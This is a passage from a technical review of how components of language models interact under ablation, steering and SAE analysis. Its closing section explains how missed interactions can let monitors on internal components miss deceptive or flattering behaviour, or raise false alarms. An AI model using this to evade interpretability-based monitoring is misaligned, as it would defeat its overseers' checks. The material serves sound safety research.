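| Sum of the measured single effects | −0.21 | −0.45 |
| The same sum times one fitted factor | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| One fitted term per row | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Fitted terms for rows and all 45 pairs | 0.92 | 0.76 |

The pairwise model had a smaller average error than the fitted additive model in all 100 divisions, at both strengths. Comparing the pairwise model with the raw sum instead would exaggerate the role of pairs, because much of the improvement over the raw sum comes from refitting the single terms. The pair from layer 9 also had the largest of the 45 pair coefficients at both strengths, even though its direct joint ablation was not among the 118 combinations.

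The pairwise model does worse under full ablation, as expected if higher-order interactions matter more for larger interventions. Every run used the same DNA sequences, so the test covers new combinations of rows but not new inputs.

### Replacement values

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares several ablation methods on the heads and MLPs of GPT-2-small in the IOI task. Its own method, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average, found by gradient descent.

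| Method | Replacement | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 11% | 0.59 |
| Mean | Average over the task's prompts | 33% | 0.83 |
| Resampled | Value on a random prompt | 18% | 0.83 |
| Optimal | Least damaging constant | 100% | 0.91 |
| Counterfactual | Value on the same prompt with other names | 89% | 1 |

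Li and Janson separate the damage from ablation into deletion, which removes information about the prompt, and spoofing, which inserts false information that may contradict what the other components carry. Zero, mean, resampled and optimal ablation all delete everything the component carried about the prompt, so any damage beyond that of optimal ablation comes from spoofing. For the median component, spoofing accounts for 89% of the damage from zero ablation.

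Optimal ablation is harder to apply to pairs than to single components, because the best constant for A when B is intact may be a poor one when B is also ablated. Choosing new constants for the joint run would avoid this, but the four runs would then differ in their constants as well as in which components are ablated.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. If two heads each have a large average output, the model may perform well without one of these averages but not without both. Zero ablation would then show an interaction that mean ablation would not.

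Contradictory values can push activations outside the range the model normally produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with natural activations that fill a disc. Suppose the disc has radius 1 and the current activation is at its centre, (0, 0). Replacing either coordinate with 1 gives a point on the edge of the disc, (1, 0) or (0, 1). Replacing both gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre.

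In this example, only the joint run produces an unnatural activation, so any unusual response to that activation is counted entirely as interaction. Taking both values from the same donor prompt would solve the problem here, because the result would be that prompt's own activation. In a full network, though, the replaced values can still conflict with components that remain intact.

Grant and colleagues tested three intervention methods, including replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and found that all three produced unnatural activations. These activations are harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, but misleading if they trigger pathways the model does not normally use.

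*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) checked whether its interventions on Gemma 3 produced unnatural activations. The interventions kept the length of the activation within 9% to 10% of the original, about the same as the natural variation between prompts. The paper also intervened at the next token as a control. The activations moved about equally far from normal at both positions, but patching recovered 24.3% of the model's stated confidence at the position of interest and −1.4% at the control. Unnatural activations alone therefore don't explain the effect. In a test for an interaction, the same check applies to the run with both components changed.

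Changing the ablation method also changes the size of the intervention. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on a matching false one. Setting it to 5 removes the difference between the statements. Setting it to 0 on the true statement moves it three times as far as swapping in the false statement's value would. Ahmad and colleagues show that zero, mean and resampled ablation all change the activation by different amounts on different prompts. Later components also responded almost linearly up to a full swap, but their response levelled off beyond it. Interaction sizes from different ablation methods are therefore not directly comparable.

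*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured how closely zero and mean ablation agree. Li and Subramani found circuits for six tasks in five models, ablated each circuit, and recorded the drop in accuracy on every task. For circuits of heads and MLPs, the drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. For circuits of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they found the circuit.

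This agreement is reassuring for claims about the total damage from ablating a circuit, but less so for claims about interactions. If we predict one method's drops from the other's, the typical error is about a quarter of the drops' standard deviation when the correlation is 0.97, and about half when it is 0.86. An interaction is a difference between such effects, so it can be smaller than this error.

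### Errors in the code

A surprising interaction can also come from code that ablates the wrong thing. Huang found that an existing program ablated heads in a way that looked natural but was mistaken. It zeroed part of the attention block's output after the block had mixed the heads together, so it removed part of every head's output. On the copying task, the resulting scores had a correlation of only 0.057 with those from correct ablation, and the two lists of the top five heads had none in common.

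Tzanakakis and colleagues found that removing one row in SmolLM2-1.7B raised the loss by 287% and removing another raised it by 2.2%, but removing both raised it by only 2.1%. The second removal cancelled almost all the damage from the first. A program that failed to restore weights properly between runs could produce the same pattern, so they wrote separate code, restored each row from its own saved copy, and measured the intact loss again after every restoration. Every value was the same, whatever the order of ablation, so the result was not an error.

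### Noise and the number of pairs

An interaction combines four measurements. If their errors are independent and each has a standard error of s, the interaction's standard error is 2s, compared with 1.4s for a single effect. Estimating an interaction as precisely as a single effect therefore takes twice as many prompts.

Searching over many pairs makes chance interactions more likely. GPT-2-small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs. If none of them interacted, about 515 would still pass a test at the 5% level, and the largest apparent interaction would typically be about 4 standard errors from zero. Chance results also cluster, because all 143 pairs that include a given head use the same estimate of its individual effect. If that estimate is too low, all those pairs will seem to do more damage together than expected, and the head will look like a hub.

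The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) uses it when ablating SAE features in many layers, which lowers the threshold to 0.00025. For 10,296 pairs, the threshold would be about 0.000005, so an interaction would have to be at least about 4.6 standard errors from zero to be significant.

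A comparison with random sets may use too few draws to pass a Bonferroni test for all pairs of heads. Huang compared the chosen heads with 1,000 random draws, which cannot give a p-value below about 0.001. Passing the test would take at least 205,919 draws.

A less strict approach is to estimate what share of the selected results are false. Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, searched medical language models for neurons that support the right answer. A neuron with no real effect had about a 2.3% chance of passing their test. In one model, 66 of the 512 candidates passed, and at most about 12 of those 66 (18%) should be false. By the same reasoning, if 2,000 pairs of heads passed a 5% test, up to 515 of them, or about a quarter, could be false. The calculation is valid only if the candidates are tested on separate data from the data used to choose them.

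### Ratios with small denominators

Researchers often divide an interaction by the sum of the single effects. This ratio is unstable when the sum is close to zero. Shreyas and colleagues ablated attention heads and selected neurons in six medical models, separately and together. The two models below have the largest positive and negative ratios. The last column shows the ratio recalculated with the sum of the single effects 0.1 higher or lower and the joint effect unchanged.

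| Model | Sum of single effects | Joint effect minus sum | Ratio | Ratio if the sum is off by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFM-OpenMed | 0.180 | +0.122 | +0.678 | +0.08 to +2.78 |
| AlphaMed-8B | 7.628 | −1.806 | −0.237 | −0.25 to −0.23 |

AFM-OpenMed has the larger ratio, but the difference in AlphaMed-8B is about 15 times as large. Shreyas and colleagues warn against comparing the two ratios. They measured each model only once, so the size of the error is unknown. They interpret the shortfall in AlphaMed-8B as redundancy, but an AND would also produce a shortfall.

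The denominator can be small because two large effects cancel. In Meditron, another of the six models, the single effects were −0.234 and +0.400, which sum to 0.166. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) avoids this cancellation by dividing by the sum of the absolute effects, which would be 0.634 in Meditron. It reports a ratio of 0.124 for a head and an MLP in a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an IOI prompt.

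Taking absolute values doesn't stabilise the ratio when both single effects are tiny, as they are for good backups. The ratio for the DNABERT-2 pair is about 71, and small errors in the single effects would change it greatly. The interaction, +2.01, is much more stable, so it is better to report that, with its standard error.

### Controls for a claimed interaction

The pairs that score highest in a search do so partly by luck, so their interactions need to be measured again on held-out prompts. Huang did this for single heads, choosing five on 100 prompts and testing them on another 100. Ablating one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads. But the evidence that these heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was weak (p = 0.078), and weaker still in a larger run with 500 examples (p = 0.274).

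**Shared background samples.** All four runs should use the same prompts and replacement values. The interaction adds the results of two runs and subtracts those of the other two, so anything that shifts all four equally cancels out. Calculating the interaction separately for each prompt preserves this cancellation, and the spread across prompts then gives the standard error.

**Size-matched random sets.** Ablating many components can damage a model regardless of what those components do. Li and Subramani therefore compare each circuit with a random set that has the same number of heads and MLPs. Huang also matches the layers. Tzanakakis and colleagues found that random rows had only 3% to 8% of the weight magnitude of their chosen rows, so they added a comparison with the largest remaining rows in the same layer.

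When testing for an interaction, the random sets should also have single effects similar to those of the sets being tested, because the false interactions produced by a curved scale grow with the product of those effects. Gong and colleagues' wrong sets, which matched the primary name-movers in depth and damage, are closer to this standard than purely random sets. The test should compare interactions rather than total damage, so every random pair needs its own joint run.

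An interaction is less likely to come from one particular replacement value if it keeps its sign under both zero and mean ablation. Its size need not match, because the two methods change activations by different amounts. A failure to replicate is harder to interpret. In five of 20 models, Tzanakakis and colleagues found that the largest activation in their chosen row had the same value and position on every input. Mean ablation at that position would change almost nothing, even if the model depended on the row, while zero ablation would remove the activation.

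## How often do model behaviours depend on interactions?

The answer depends on what counts as a component, how strong the interventions are and how large an interaction has to be to count. Changing the discovery method alone changed the measured shares of AND, OR and ADDER gates. Ma and colleagues measured how much of a model's output comes from interactions between SAE features, for six tasks in three models. If interactions of any size count, all 18 combinations of model and task depend on them. If interactions have to explain at least 5% of the variation in the output on a typical prompt, five combinations do, and none do if the threshold is 10%.

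ProxySPEX's gains over first-order regression don't settle the matter either, since most of them come from masking inputs.

### What single effects leave unexplained

For each prompt, Ma and colleagues switch on and off the 16 SAE features with the strongest activations at one layer and one token. They leave the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct, so the model with all 16 features on is exactly the original. They record one output number, usually a logit difference, for each of 384 random subsets of these features. They then fit a first-order model to 256 of the subsets and test it on the other 128.

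Their measure is the SAE Additivity Residual (SAR):

SAR₁ = (mean squared error of the best first-order model) ÷ (variance of the output across subsets).

A residual of 0.05 means that single effects explain 95% of the variance. Ma and colleagues prove that, if each feature is on or off independently, SAR₁ is exactly the share of variance due to interactions of all orders. When features are on half the time, the interaction variance is the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients for groups of two or more features. Because this includes higher-order terms, a pair whose interaction reverses from one context to another still counts. SAR₁ is 0 for a sum, 1/3 for an AND or an OR of two components, 4/7 for an AND of three, and 1 for an exclusive-or.

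The table gives the median over 1,000 prompts for each combination, at one layer per model.

| Task | Gemma-3-4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated name | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| Choice of pronoun | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.082 |
| Factual recall | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.077 |
| IOI | 0.042 | 0.015 | 0.042 |
| Greater-than comparison | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.056 |

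Ma and colleagues tested 57 combinations of model, layer and task, and the median residual was positive in every one. When they replaced the model's output with a linear function of the activation, the residual was below 10⁻¹², so the positive values are not rounding errors. The size of the residual is more informative than its sign, because a positive residual shows only that the rest of the model isn't exactly linear over the tested activations, as expected of a transformer.

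The residual can be small even when two features fully back each other up. Suppose two of the 16 features form an OR that adds 1 to the output, and each of the other 14 adds ½ regardless of the rest. The 16 single-feature terms and the one pair term each contribute 1/16 to the variance, so the residual is 1/17, or about 0.06. This is within the range in the table, but a search that removes one feature at a time would miss both features in the pair.

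### Earlier layers, more features and stronger interventions

The results above come from fairly late layers, where the residual tends to be small. The next table compares the earliest and latest layers that Ma and colleagues tested in each model.

| Task | Gemma-3-4B, layers 9 and 29 | Mistral-7B, layers 8 and 24 | Llama-3.1-8B, layers 8 and 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated name | 0.11 → 0.01 | 0.18 → 0.02 | 0.20 → 0.26 |
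| Factual recall | 0.17 → 0.08 | 0.27 → 0.06 | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| IOI | 0.23 → 0.07 | 0.13 → 0.02 | 0.22 → 0.18 |

With a threshold of 10%, all nine combinations count as depending on interactions at the early layer, but only two do at the late one. Comparing only these two layers can understate how much the choice of layer matters. For Llama, the residual for copying is 0.045 at layer 21, the layer used in the first table, but 0.20 at layer 8 and 0.26 at layer 27.

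One reason for the usual decline is that fewer nonlinear steps remain after a later layer. Ma and colleagues found the same decline in eight of nine cases when they replaced the SAE features with random combinations of them, so the features can't fully explain it.

The residual also tends to rise with the number of features. In Gemma-3-1B, going from 6 features to 20 raised it from 0.046 to 0.087 for greater-than comparison and from 0.021 to 0.032 for copying. Weaker interventions usually lower the residual. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each feature's contribution, it fell in eight of the nine combinations they tested, as expected of a smooth function.

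### What pair terms add

Single effects alone rank subsets well. Across the 18 combinations, the rank correlation between predicted and measured outputs averaged 0.978 on held-out subsets. Adding pair terms raised the average to 0.996 and improved the correlation in every combination.

The gain is small in absolute terms because the first-order model left little room for improvement, but it matters more for finding the best subset. The subset with the highest predicted output falls short of the best one by 2.7% of the range between the best and worst subsets under the first-order model, and by 0.5% under the pairwise model.

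Ma and colleagues also prove that the residual limits the first-order model's ranking errors. If the model puts two random subsets in the wrong order, its error on the difference between their outputs must be at least as large as the true difference. Wrongly ordered pairs can therefore account for at most a share SAR₁ of all the squared differences in output. In practice the share is much smaller. For pronouns in Llama, it is 0.004, while the residual is about 0.08.

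Adding coefficients can improve a fit even if they describe nothing real. To check for this, Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pair terms with 120 triple terms chosen at random from the 560 possible ones. The pairwise model ranked unseen subsets better than the triple model in all 18 combinations, so pairs are more useful than an arbitrary set of triples, though a few specific triples could still matter.

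Pairwise interactions account for most of what single effects miss. Including them removed 83% of the residual for factual recall in Mistral-7B, but only 28% for greater-than comparison in Gemma-3-4B. These percentages are probably too low, because estimating 137 coefficients from 256 subsets adds error of its own. In standard theory, estimating p regression coefficients from n samples multiplies the error on new data by roughly 1 + p/(n − p − 1), which is 2.2 here. The study's pairwise residual was 3.4 times as large with 160 subsets as with 256, close to the 3.3 that this formula predicts. Correcting for the estimation error would raise the 28% to roughly 65%.

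### Combining steering directions

Steering means adding a feature's direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. People often choose steering features one at a time and then use several together, which works as planned only if the combined effect is the sum of the separate effects.

Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering features for Llama-3.1-8B, each in a different layer between 12 and 30. They measured accuracy with 1,024 combinations of these features on 1,400 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering 14 subjects. They fitted their models to half of the combinations and tested them on the other half.

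| Model | Residual | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Single effects | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Single effects and pairs | 0.39 | 0.78 |

Most of the variation in accuracy is therefore not a sum of single effects, whereas the residuals above were only 0.02 to 0.08. But the steering experiment also differs from the earlier one in that it adds directions instead of removing what is already there, acts on 16 layers instead of one, and measures accuracy instead of logits. Accuracy can show interactions even if the effects on the logits add up. Repeating the steering experiment with logit differences would show how much of the 0.64 comes from the model rather than from the use of accuracy as the measure.

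The estimate is also imprecise. Ma and colleagues got a first-order residual of 0.78 for the same 16 directions when they used 384 combinations instead of 1,024. The residual was 0.26 when they used only six directions.

Results vary widely by subject. Pair terms improved the ranking in 10 of the 14 subjects, most of all in chemistry, where the rank correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.71. In law it fell from 0.51 to 0.42, and the residual rose from 0.77 to 0.93. Steering directions probably do have some pair interactions on law questions, but they are too weak to make up for the error from estimating them. By the formula above, fitting useless pair terms to 512 combinations would raise the residual by about a third, and it rose by only a fifth. Each subject also has only 100 questions, so a few changed answers make a visible difference.

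### Do the features interact because of how we define them?

Rotating the SAE features changes how much they interact. In this test, Ma and colleagues replace the 16 contributions with 16 mixtures of them that span the same space and have the same sum. This changes the states with only some of them on, but not the states with all of them on or all of them off.

A case with four contributions, d₁ to d₄, shows how a rotation can create an interaction. One allowed rotation replaces the first two with

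e₁ = ½(d₁ − d₂ + d₃ + d₄) and e₂ = ½(−d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄),

and the other two with similar mixtures. Suppose a neuron later in the network applies ReLU to the amount of d₁ and ignores everything else. With the original features, d₁ has an effect of 1 and nothing interacts. With the rotated ones, e₁ alone supplies ½ of d₁, so the neuron outputs ½. Alone, e₂ supplies −½, which ReLU turns into 0. Together they supply 0, so the output is again 0. The interaction of e₁ and e₂ is 0 − ½ − 0 + 0 = −½, although the network has not changed.

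In all 18 combinations of model and task, the median residual was lower for the SAE features than for random rotations. These are some of the largest and smallest gaps, from 100 prompts per combination with eight rotations each.

| Model and task | SAE features | Rotated features | Prompts where SAE features interact less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, choice of pronoun | 0.024 | 0.141 | 98% |
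| Mistral-7B, subject–verb agreement | 0.022 | 0.120 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than comparison | 0.063 | 0.178 | 100% |
| Gemma-3-4B, IOI | 0.021 | 0.024 | 66% |
| Mistral-7B, greater-than comparison | 0.065 | 0.066 | 54% |

The rotation preserves total squared length, so the subsets move the activation equally far from its average, in the root-mean-square sense, under both splits. The size of the interventions therefore doesn't explain the gap. The most interesting explanation, illustrated by the example, is that later parts of the network respond to SAE features separately. But the rotated subsets can also produce activations that the SAE never could. An SAE feature is either inactive or positive, while e₂ alone contains a negative amount of d₁. The network's reaction to such activations could account for some of the extra interaction. Under either explanation, the amount of interaction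 depends partly on the dictionary.

A random rotation is also a weak baseline. Researchers choosing between dictionaries would want to know which real one gives the most additive features, and reconstruction error, the usual measure of SAE quality, doesn't measure that. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at the same layer of Gemma-3-1B. On three tasks, prompts with a higher residual had more errors in the predicted direction of an ablation's effect, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.43. The correlations between reconstruction error and the same errors were between −0.11 and −0.01.

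### Building products into the dictionary

A dictionary can also represent interactions explicitly. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, use the example of Starbucks. An ordinary SAE can give the company a feature of its own, which hides its relation to stars and coffee. Or it can activate a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature, which would look the same as a text that happens to mention both. PolySAE keeps the ordinary method of computing feature activations z but adds products when it rebuilds the model's activation:

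rebuilt activation = constant + Σ zᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ zᵢzⱼzₖcᵢⱼₖ,

where a, b and c are directions for single features, pairs and triples. With 16,384 features, a free direction for each pair would require about 134 million directions. For GPT-2-small, PolySAE instead compresses the features into 64 numbers, squares and cubes each number, and learns a direction for each result. This adds only about 3% to the number of parameters, but it means that all pairs share the same 64 patterns. The squares also include each feature's product with itself, which is curvature and not interaction.

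Koromilas and colleagues trained 12 pairs of dictionaries across four models and three kinds of SAE. They then used the single most informative feature to classify texts, for example by topic or language. PolySAE improved the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by about 8 points. It also spread the activations for different classes further apart.

These gains are limited evidence for interactions. The classifier uses individual features, not their products, so the result shows that training with products changes which features the dictionary learns. The advantage also shrinks from 8.3 to 5.5 points when the classifier can use five features instead of one. PolySAE can represent everything an ordinary SAE can, plus products of features, so it should reconstruct activations more accurately if those products were an important part of them. But its reconstruction error was higher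 in seven of the 12 comparisons, lower in three and equal in two.

PolySAE also requires the shared directions to be at right angles. In GPT-2-small, this requirement raised the F1 score from 75.0 to 77.9, compared with 67.1 for the ordinary SAE. All three versions in that comparison contain products, so the comparison doesn't show how well the requirement would work without products.

Koromilas and colleagues offer further evidence that the products are meaningful. The strength of a pair's product term has a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the two features occur together, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of ordinary SAE features. The 0.82 is high almost by construction, because covariance and co-occurrence are both calculated from the same activations. The low correlation for product terms shows that they don't simply measure how often features co-occur, but meaningless terms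 could also have a correlation near zero.

In a more direct check, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to rate whether texts in which both features of a pair were active expressed a combination of their meanings. Of about 50 million pairs, 292,361 (roughly 0.6%) had a non-negligible product term. GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 of these, and 12% scored above 0.9 out of 1. That 12% would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for random pairs of features.

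They also steered GPT-2-small towards combined concepts. Adding PolySAE's directions for "Canada" and "oil" made the model complete a sentence about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL", while the ordinary SAE's directions produced "Trans Mountain". PolySAE did better on 21 of 27 concepts. But the researchers added only the two single-feature directions, not the product term, so the test supports the quality of the single directions and provides little evidence about the products.

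PolySAE's products also model how features combine to make up an activation, while the SAR residual measures how the rest of the network responds to that activation. All the SAEs that Ma and colleagues tested reconstruct activations as plain sums, so it is unknown whether PolySAE's features would interact less. In theory, a dedicated "Starbucks" feature would reduce interactions, because the dictionary would represent the combination as a single entry and its parts would no longer need to account for it jointly.

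### What sixteen active features cannot show

The SAR experiment tests only the 16 most active features, so it can't include features that are silent in the intact model, as many backups could be. All other active features stay on in every run, which also hides some redundancy. If a tested feature has a substitute outside the 16, removing the tested feature changes nothing in any subset, so the pair adds nothing to the residual.

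The intervention also acts at a single layer and token. Suppose a feature at layer 10 and another at layer 20 can each produce the answer. An experiment at layer 10 switches only the first. If the second then produces the answer, the first seems to have a small effect. Compensation by later layers shows up in the residual only if it depends on which combination of earlier features is missing, for example if it begins only after two are removed.

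The steering experiment spans many layers, but it adds directions, so it doesn't test whether existing features substitute for one another. Testing this requires removing components from several layers at once, as some researchers have done with attention heads.

### Removing groups of heads

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, first grouped GPT-2-small's attention heads using only the model's weights. Each head reads from some directions of the residual stream and writes to others. For every pair of heads, Wang computed how well the directions the earlier head writes to match those the later head reads from. A clustering algorithm then divided the heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contains the five main induction heads, which let the model continue a sequence it has seen before.

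The test sequence consists of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. Because the tokens are random, a model can predict only the second half, by copying the first. The copying gain is the average loss (the negative log-probability of the correct token) on the first half minus the average loss on the second. Wang replaced the outputs of selected heads with their averages and measured how much of this gain disappeared.

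Within this one community, ablating two sets of heads together destroyed more than the sum of their separate losses in one case and less in another. Ablating the previous-token head 4.11 alone destroyed 1.9% of the gain, and ablating 24 other heads, none of them main induction heads, destroyed 13.5%. These sum to 15.4%, but ablating all 25 together destroyed 72.9%, so the head and the group each seem to compensate for the loss of the other. Ablating the five main induction heads destroyed 60.8%. Adding the 72.9% for the other 25 gives 133.7%, but ablating all 30 destroyed 94.7%. A joint loss below the sum is typical of an AND, which makes sense here because induction heads need input from previous-token heads.

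Wang interprets the failure to add up as a sign of redundancy, which fits the first comparison but not the second. The output measure could also exaggerate the failure to add up in both comparisons. The intact model's loss on the second half is only 0.21, so moderate damage to a confident prediction raises the loss only slightly until the right token is no longer the most likely. Once 100% of the gain is gone, further damage can do little more, so two large effects have to overlap.

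Wang repeated the ablation in five more models. All figures in the next table are percentages of the copying gain. The induction heads are those among each model's five strongest that are in the community.

| Model | Heads in community | Induction heads alone | Rest of community | Sum | Whole community | Random outside heads, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 30 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 133.7 | 94.7 | 2.4 |
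| GPT-2-medium | 47 | 4.7 | 75.4 | 80.1 | 93.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2-large | 184 | 1.0 | 102.0 | 103.0 | 108.5 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7 | 100.5 | 164.2 | 101.3 | 63.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 25 | 18.5 | 92.1 | 110.6 | 86.2 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 35.7 | 96.9 | 132.6 | 97.1 | 2.9 |

GPT-2-medium provides the clearest sign that the induction heads themselves have backups. Ablating its five strongest induction heads removes only 4.7% of the gain, and the joint loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses by 13 points. GPT-2-large also loses very little without its main induction heads, but in that model even ablating random heads removes a quarter of the gain. In GPT-Neo, ablating random heads does so much damage that Wang treats the result as a caveat and not as evidence. The Pythia-2.8B community contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, so we can learn little from it about which heads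 interact.

### Newly formed circuits

Dong (2026) argues in *The Kinetics of Training* that a new capability appears during training when the last missing parts of its circuit form together, and that having all but one of the parts gives almost no benefit. Across seven capabilities in Pythia language models of three sizes, ablating one part of the circuit left a median of 17% of the capability, while ablating a random head outside the circuit left 100%.

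If the parts contributed equal and independent shares, removing one of two would leave 50% of the capability, and removing one of six would leave 83%. In all 32 cases that could distinguish these predictions from Dong's, the remaining capability supported the view that every part is needed. If removing either of two parts loses 83% of a capability, their effects can't be additive, because the losses would sum to 166%. These heads therefore interact, like the inputs to a logical AND.

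The 32 out of 32 result partly reflects how Dong defines a circuit, so it doesn't show that most circuits work this way. Dong counts a head as part of a circuit only if ablating it alone destroys the capability, at a checkpoint taken just after the capability appears. This excludes heads with a working backup and selects those that act like inputs to an AND. The p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ is about the chance of a fair coin landing tails 32 times in a row. That calculation treats the cases as independent, even though many come from the same models.

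Dong also trained small two-layer transformers on tasks with a known number of parts. In one, the answer is the parity of K bits, so knowing fewer than K of them gives no information about it. Dong first trained networks to use some of the bits, then measured how long they took to learn the rest. With three bits missing, the median time was 4,550 steps when K was three, 6,225 when it was four and 5,412 when it was five. The time depended mostly on how many parts were missing and hardly at all on the size of the circuit. This supports the account of how joint dependence slows learning, but natural tasks may allow partial progress, which parity rules out by design.

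Another of these tasks shows why the task alone doesn't reveal how many parts a network needs. Some tokens were the sum of the K tokens before them, modulo 64. When two such tokens occur in a row, subtracting one sum from the other gives

sₜ = 2sₜ₋₁ − sₜ₋ₖ₋₁,

so the network needs only two earlier tokens, whatever K is. With K = 2, the networks learned the real sum. With K = 3 or more, they learned the shortcut, and their accuracy was near chance on tokens where it doesn't work. A task that seems to need a six-way combination took only 962 steps to learn, because the network had found a route with two parts.

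### Why the results are compatible

Features at a late layer add up almost perfectly, groups of heads back each other up, and new circuits fail if one part is missing. These findings are compatible because they come from measurements of different things.

The residual is an average over random subsets, divided by the total variation, while in an ablation study researchers test specific components they believe are important. In the earlier example with 16 features, interactions explain 6% of the variance, yet two of the features are perfect substitutes.

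Position in the network matters as well. The features in the SAR experiment are all at one layer, so they can interact only through later computation. The heads in a copying circuit act in sequence, and removing any indispensable head stops the rest from working. In GPT-2-small, the five main induction heads are in layers 5 to 7. On a name-copying task, Ma and colleagues measured a residual of 0.30 for features at layer 4, before these heads have acted, and 0.01 at layer 10, after they have finished. By layer 10, the result of a joint computation may already be available as one feature. If so, the residual there would be small because the interactions happened earlier, and copying would still depend on them.

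Further training could explain the difference between new and finished circuits. A circuit may start without backups and acquire them later, in which case Dong's ANDs and Wang's redundancy would each be right for the stage studied. Dong's selection of necessary heads could also explain the difference by itself. One observation suggests that redundancy can exist early. An attempt to test the causal role of a precursor, a component that develops before the capability, was inconclusive because the precursor was redundant. Tracking the same heads from when a capability first appears until the end of training, and ablating them singly and in groups, would separate these explanations.

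### Models and tasks tested

The largest model in any of these studies has 8 billion parameters. Ma and colleagues used seven models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-8B, but tested the three smallest only on copying. Koromilas and colleagues studied models with up to 2 billion parameters but steered only GPT-2-small. The largest model in Wang's head ablations has 2.8 billion parameters, and the largest in Dong's experiments has 1.4 billion. Most of the tasks are short prompts with one correct next token, although Ma and colleagues also report results on five harder benchmarks. In the MMLU-Pro steering test, the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

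Copying is the only task that Ma and colleagues ran on all seven models:

| Model | Residual at earliest layer tested | Residual at latest layer tested |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.14 | 0.001 |
| GPT-2-small (124M) | 0.30 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.17 | 0.007 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.18 | 0.020 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.20 | 0.256 |

At the latest layer tested, the residual tends to be higher in larger models. But layer 5 is the last layer in Pythia-70M, while Mistral-7B has seven more layers after layer 24, so the larger models have more computation left in which features can interact. The SAEs also come from different sources, and the earliest layer shows no clear trend with size, so we can't reliably predict from these results how much features interact in much larger models.

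## What do missed interactions cost claims about safety?

Safety researchers use interpretability to learn what produces a behaviour such as deception or flattery, and whether they can remove or detect it. Their conclusions about a component, A, often take one of four forms, and each can be wrong if A interacts with another component, B.

| Claim | Case in which it fails | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
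| A causes the behaviour | AND | A has no effect when B is off |
| Removing A removes the behaviour | OR | B still produces it |
| No component produces the behaviour, since no single ablation changes it | OR | A and B cover for each other |
| A monitor on A will catch the behaviour | AND, OR | With AND, false alarms when only A is on; with OR, silence when only B is on |

These failures follow from the definitions, but how often they happen has to be measured. Most of the relevant experiments use simple tasks or mild behaviours, so much of the harm to safety work is still inferred.

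### "This circuit causes the behaviour"

The evidence for a causal claim usually comes from one set of prompts. Those prompts also determine which other components are active, so a component that has an effect only when another is active may pass the test on those prompts and do nothing on others.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on other versions. They wrote several variants of each of four simple tasks (for example, indirect object identification with two people or with three) and found a circuit for each variant. They scored each circuit on the other variants of its task. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than ablating everything. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each circuit worked on the other variant's prompts.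 In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. In a task that asks which object is in a given box, Qwen2.5-7B's circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

A highly faithful circuit can still combine separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues also mixed arithmetic problems with the box task and extracted a single circuit from Llama-3.1-8B. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as that of circuits found for each task separately. Yet the arithmetic circuit scored only −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit 0.12 on arithmetic, so the mixed circuit evidently contained two mechanisms. Similarly, a circuit found on a varied set of deceptive answers could be faithful to all of them and still combine several kinds of deception, each with its own causes. Rai and colleagues did not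 test deception, so this is an inference.

The reverse mistake is to assume that two different circuits implement different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on a copying task in five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, varying only how common the tokens were. The 75 circuits differed in their edges, even between repeated runs on tokens of similar frequency. But edges that appeared only for rare tokens also helped with common ones, and in every model except the smallest, a core of edges shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. As a check, they trained small models to follow two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

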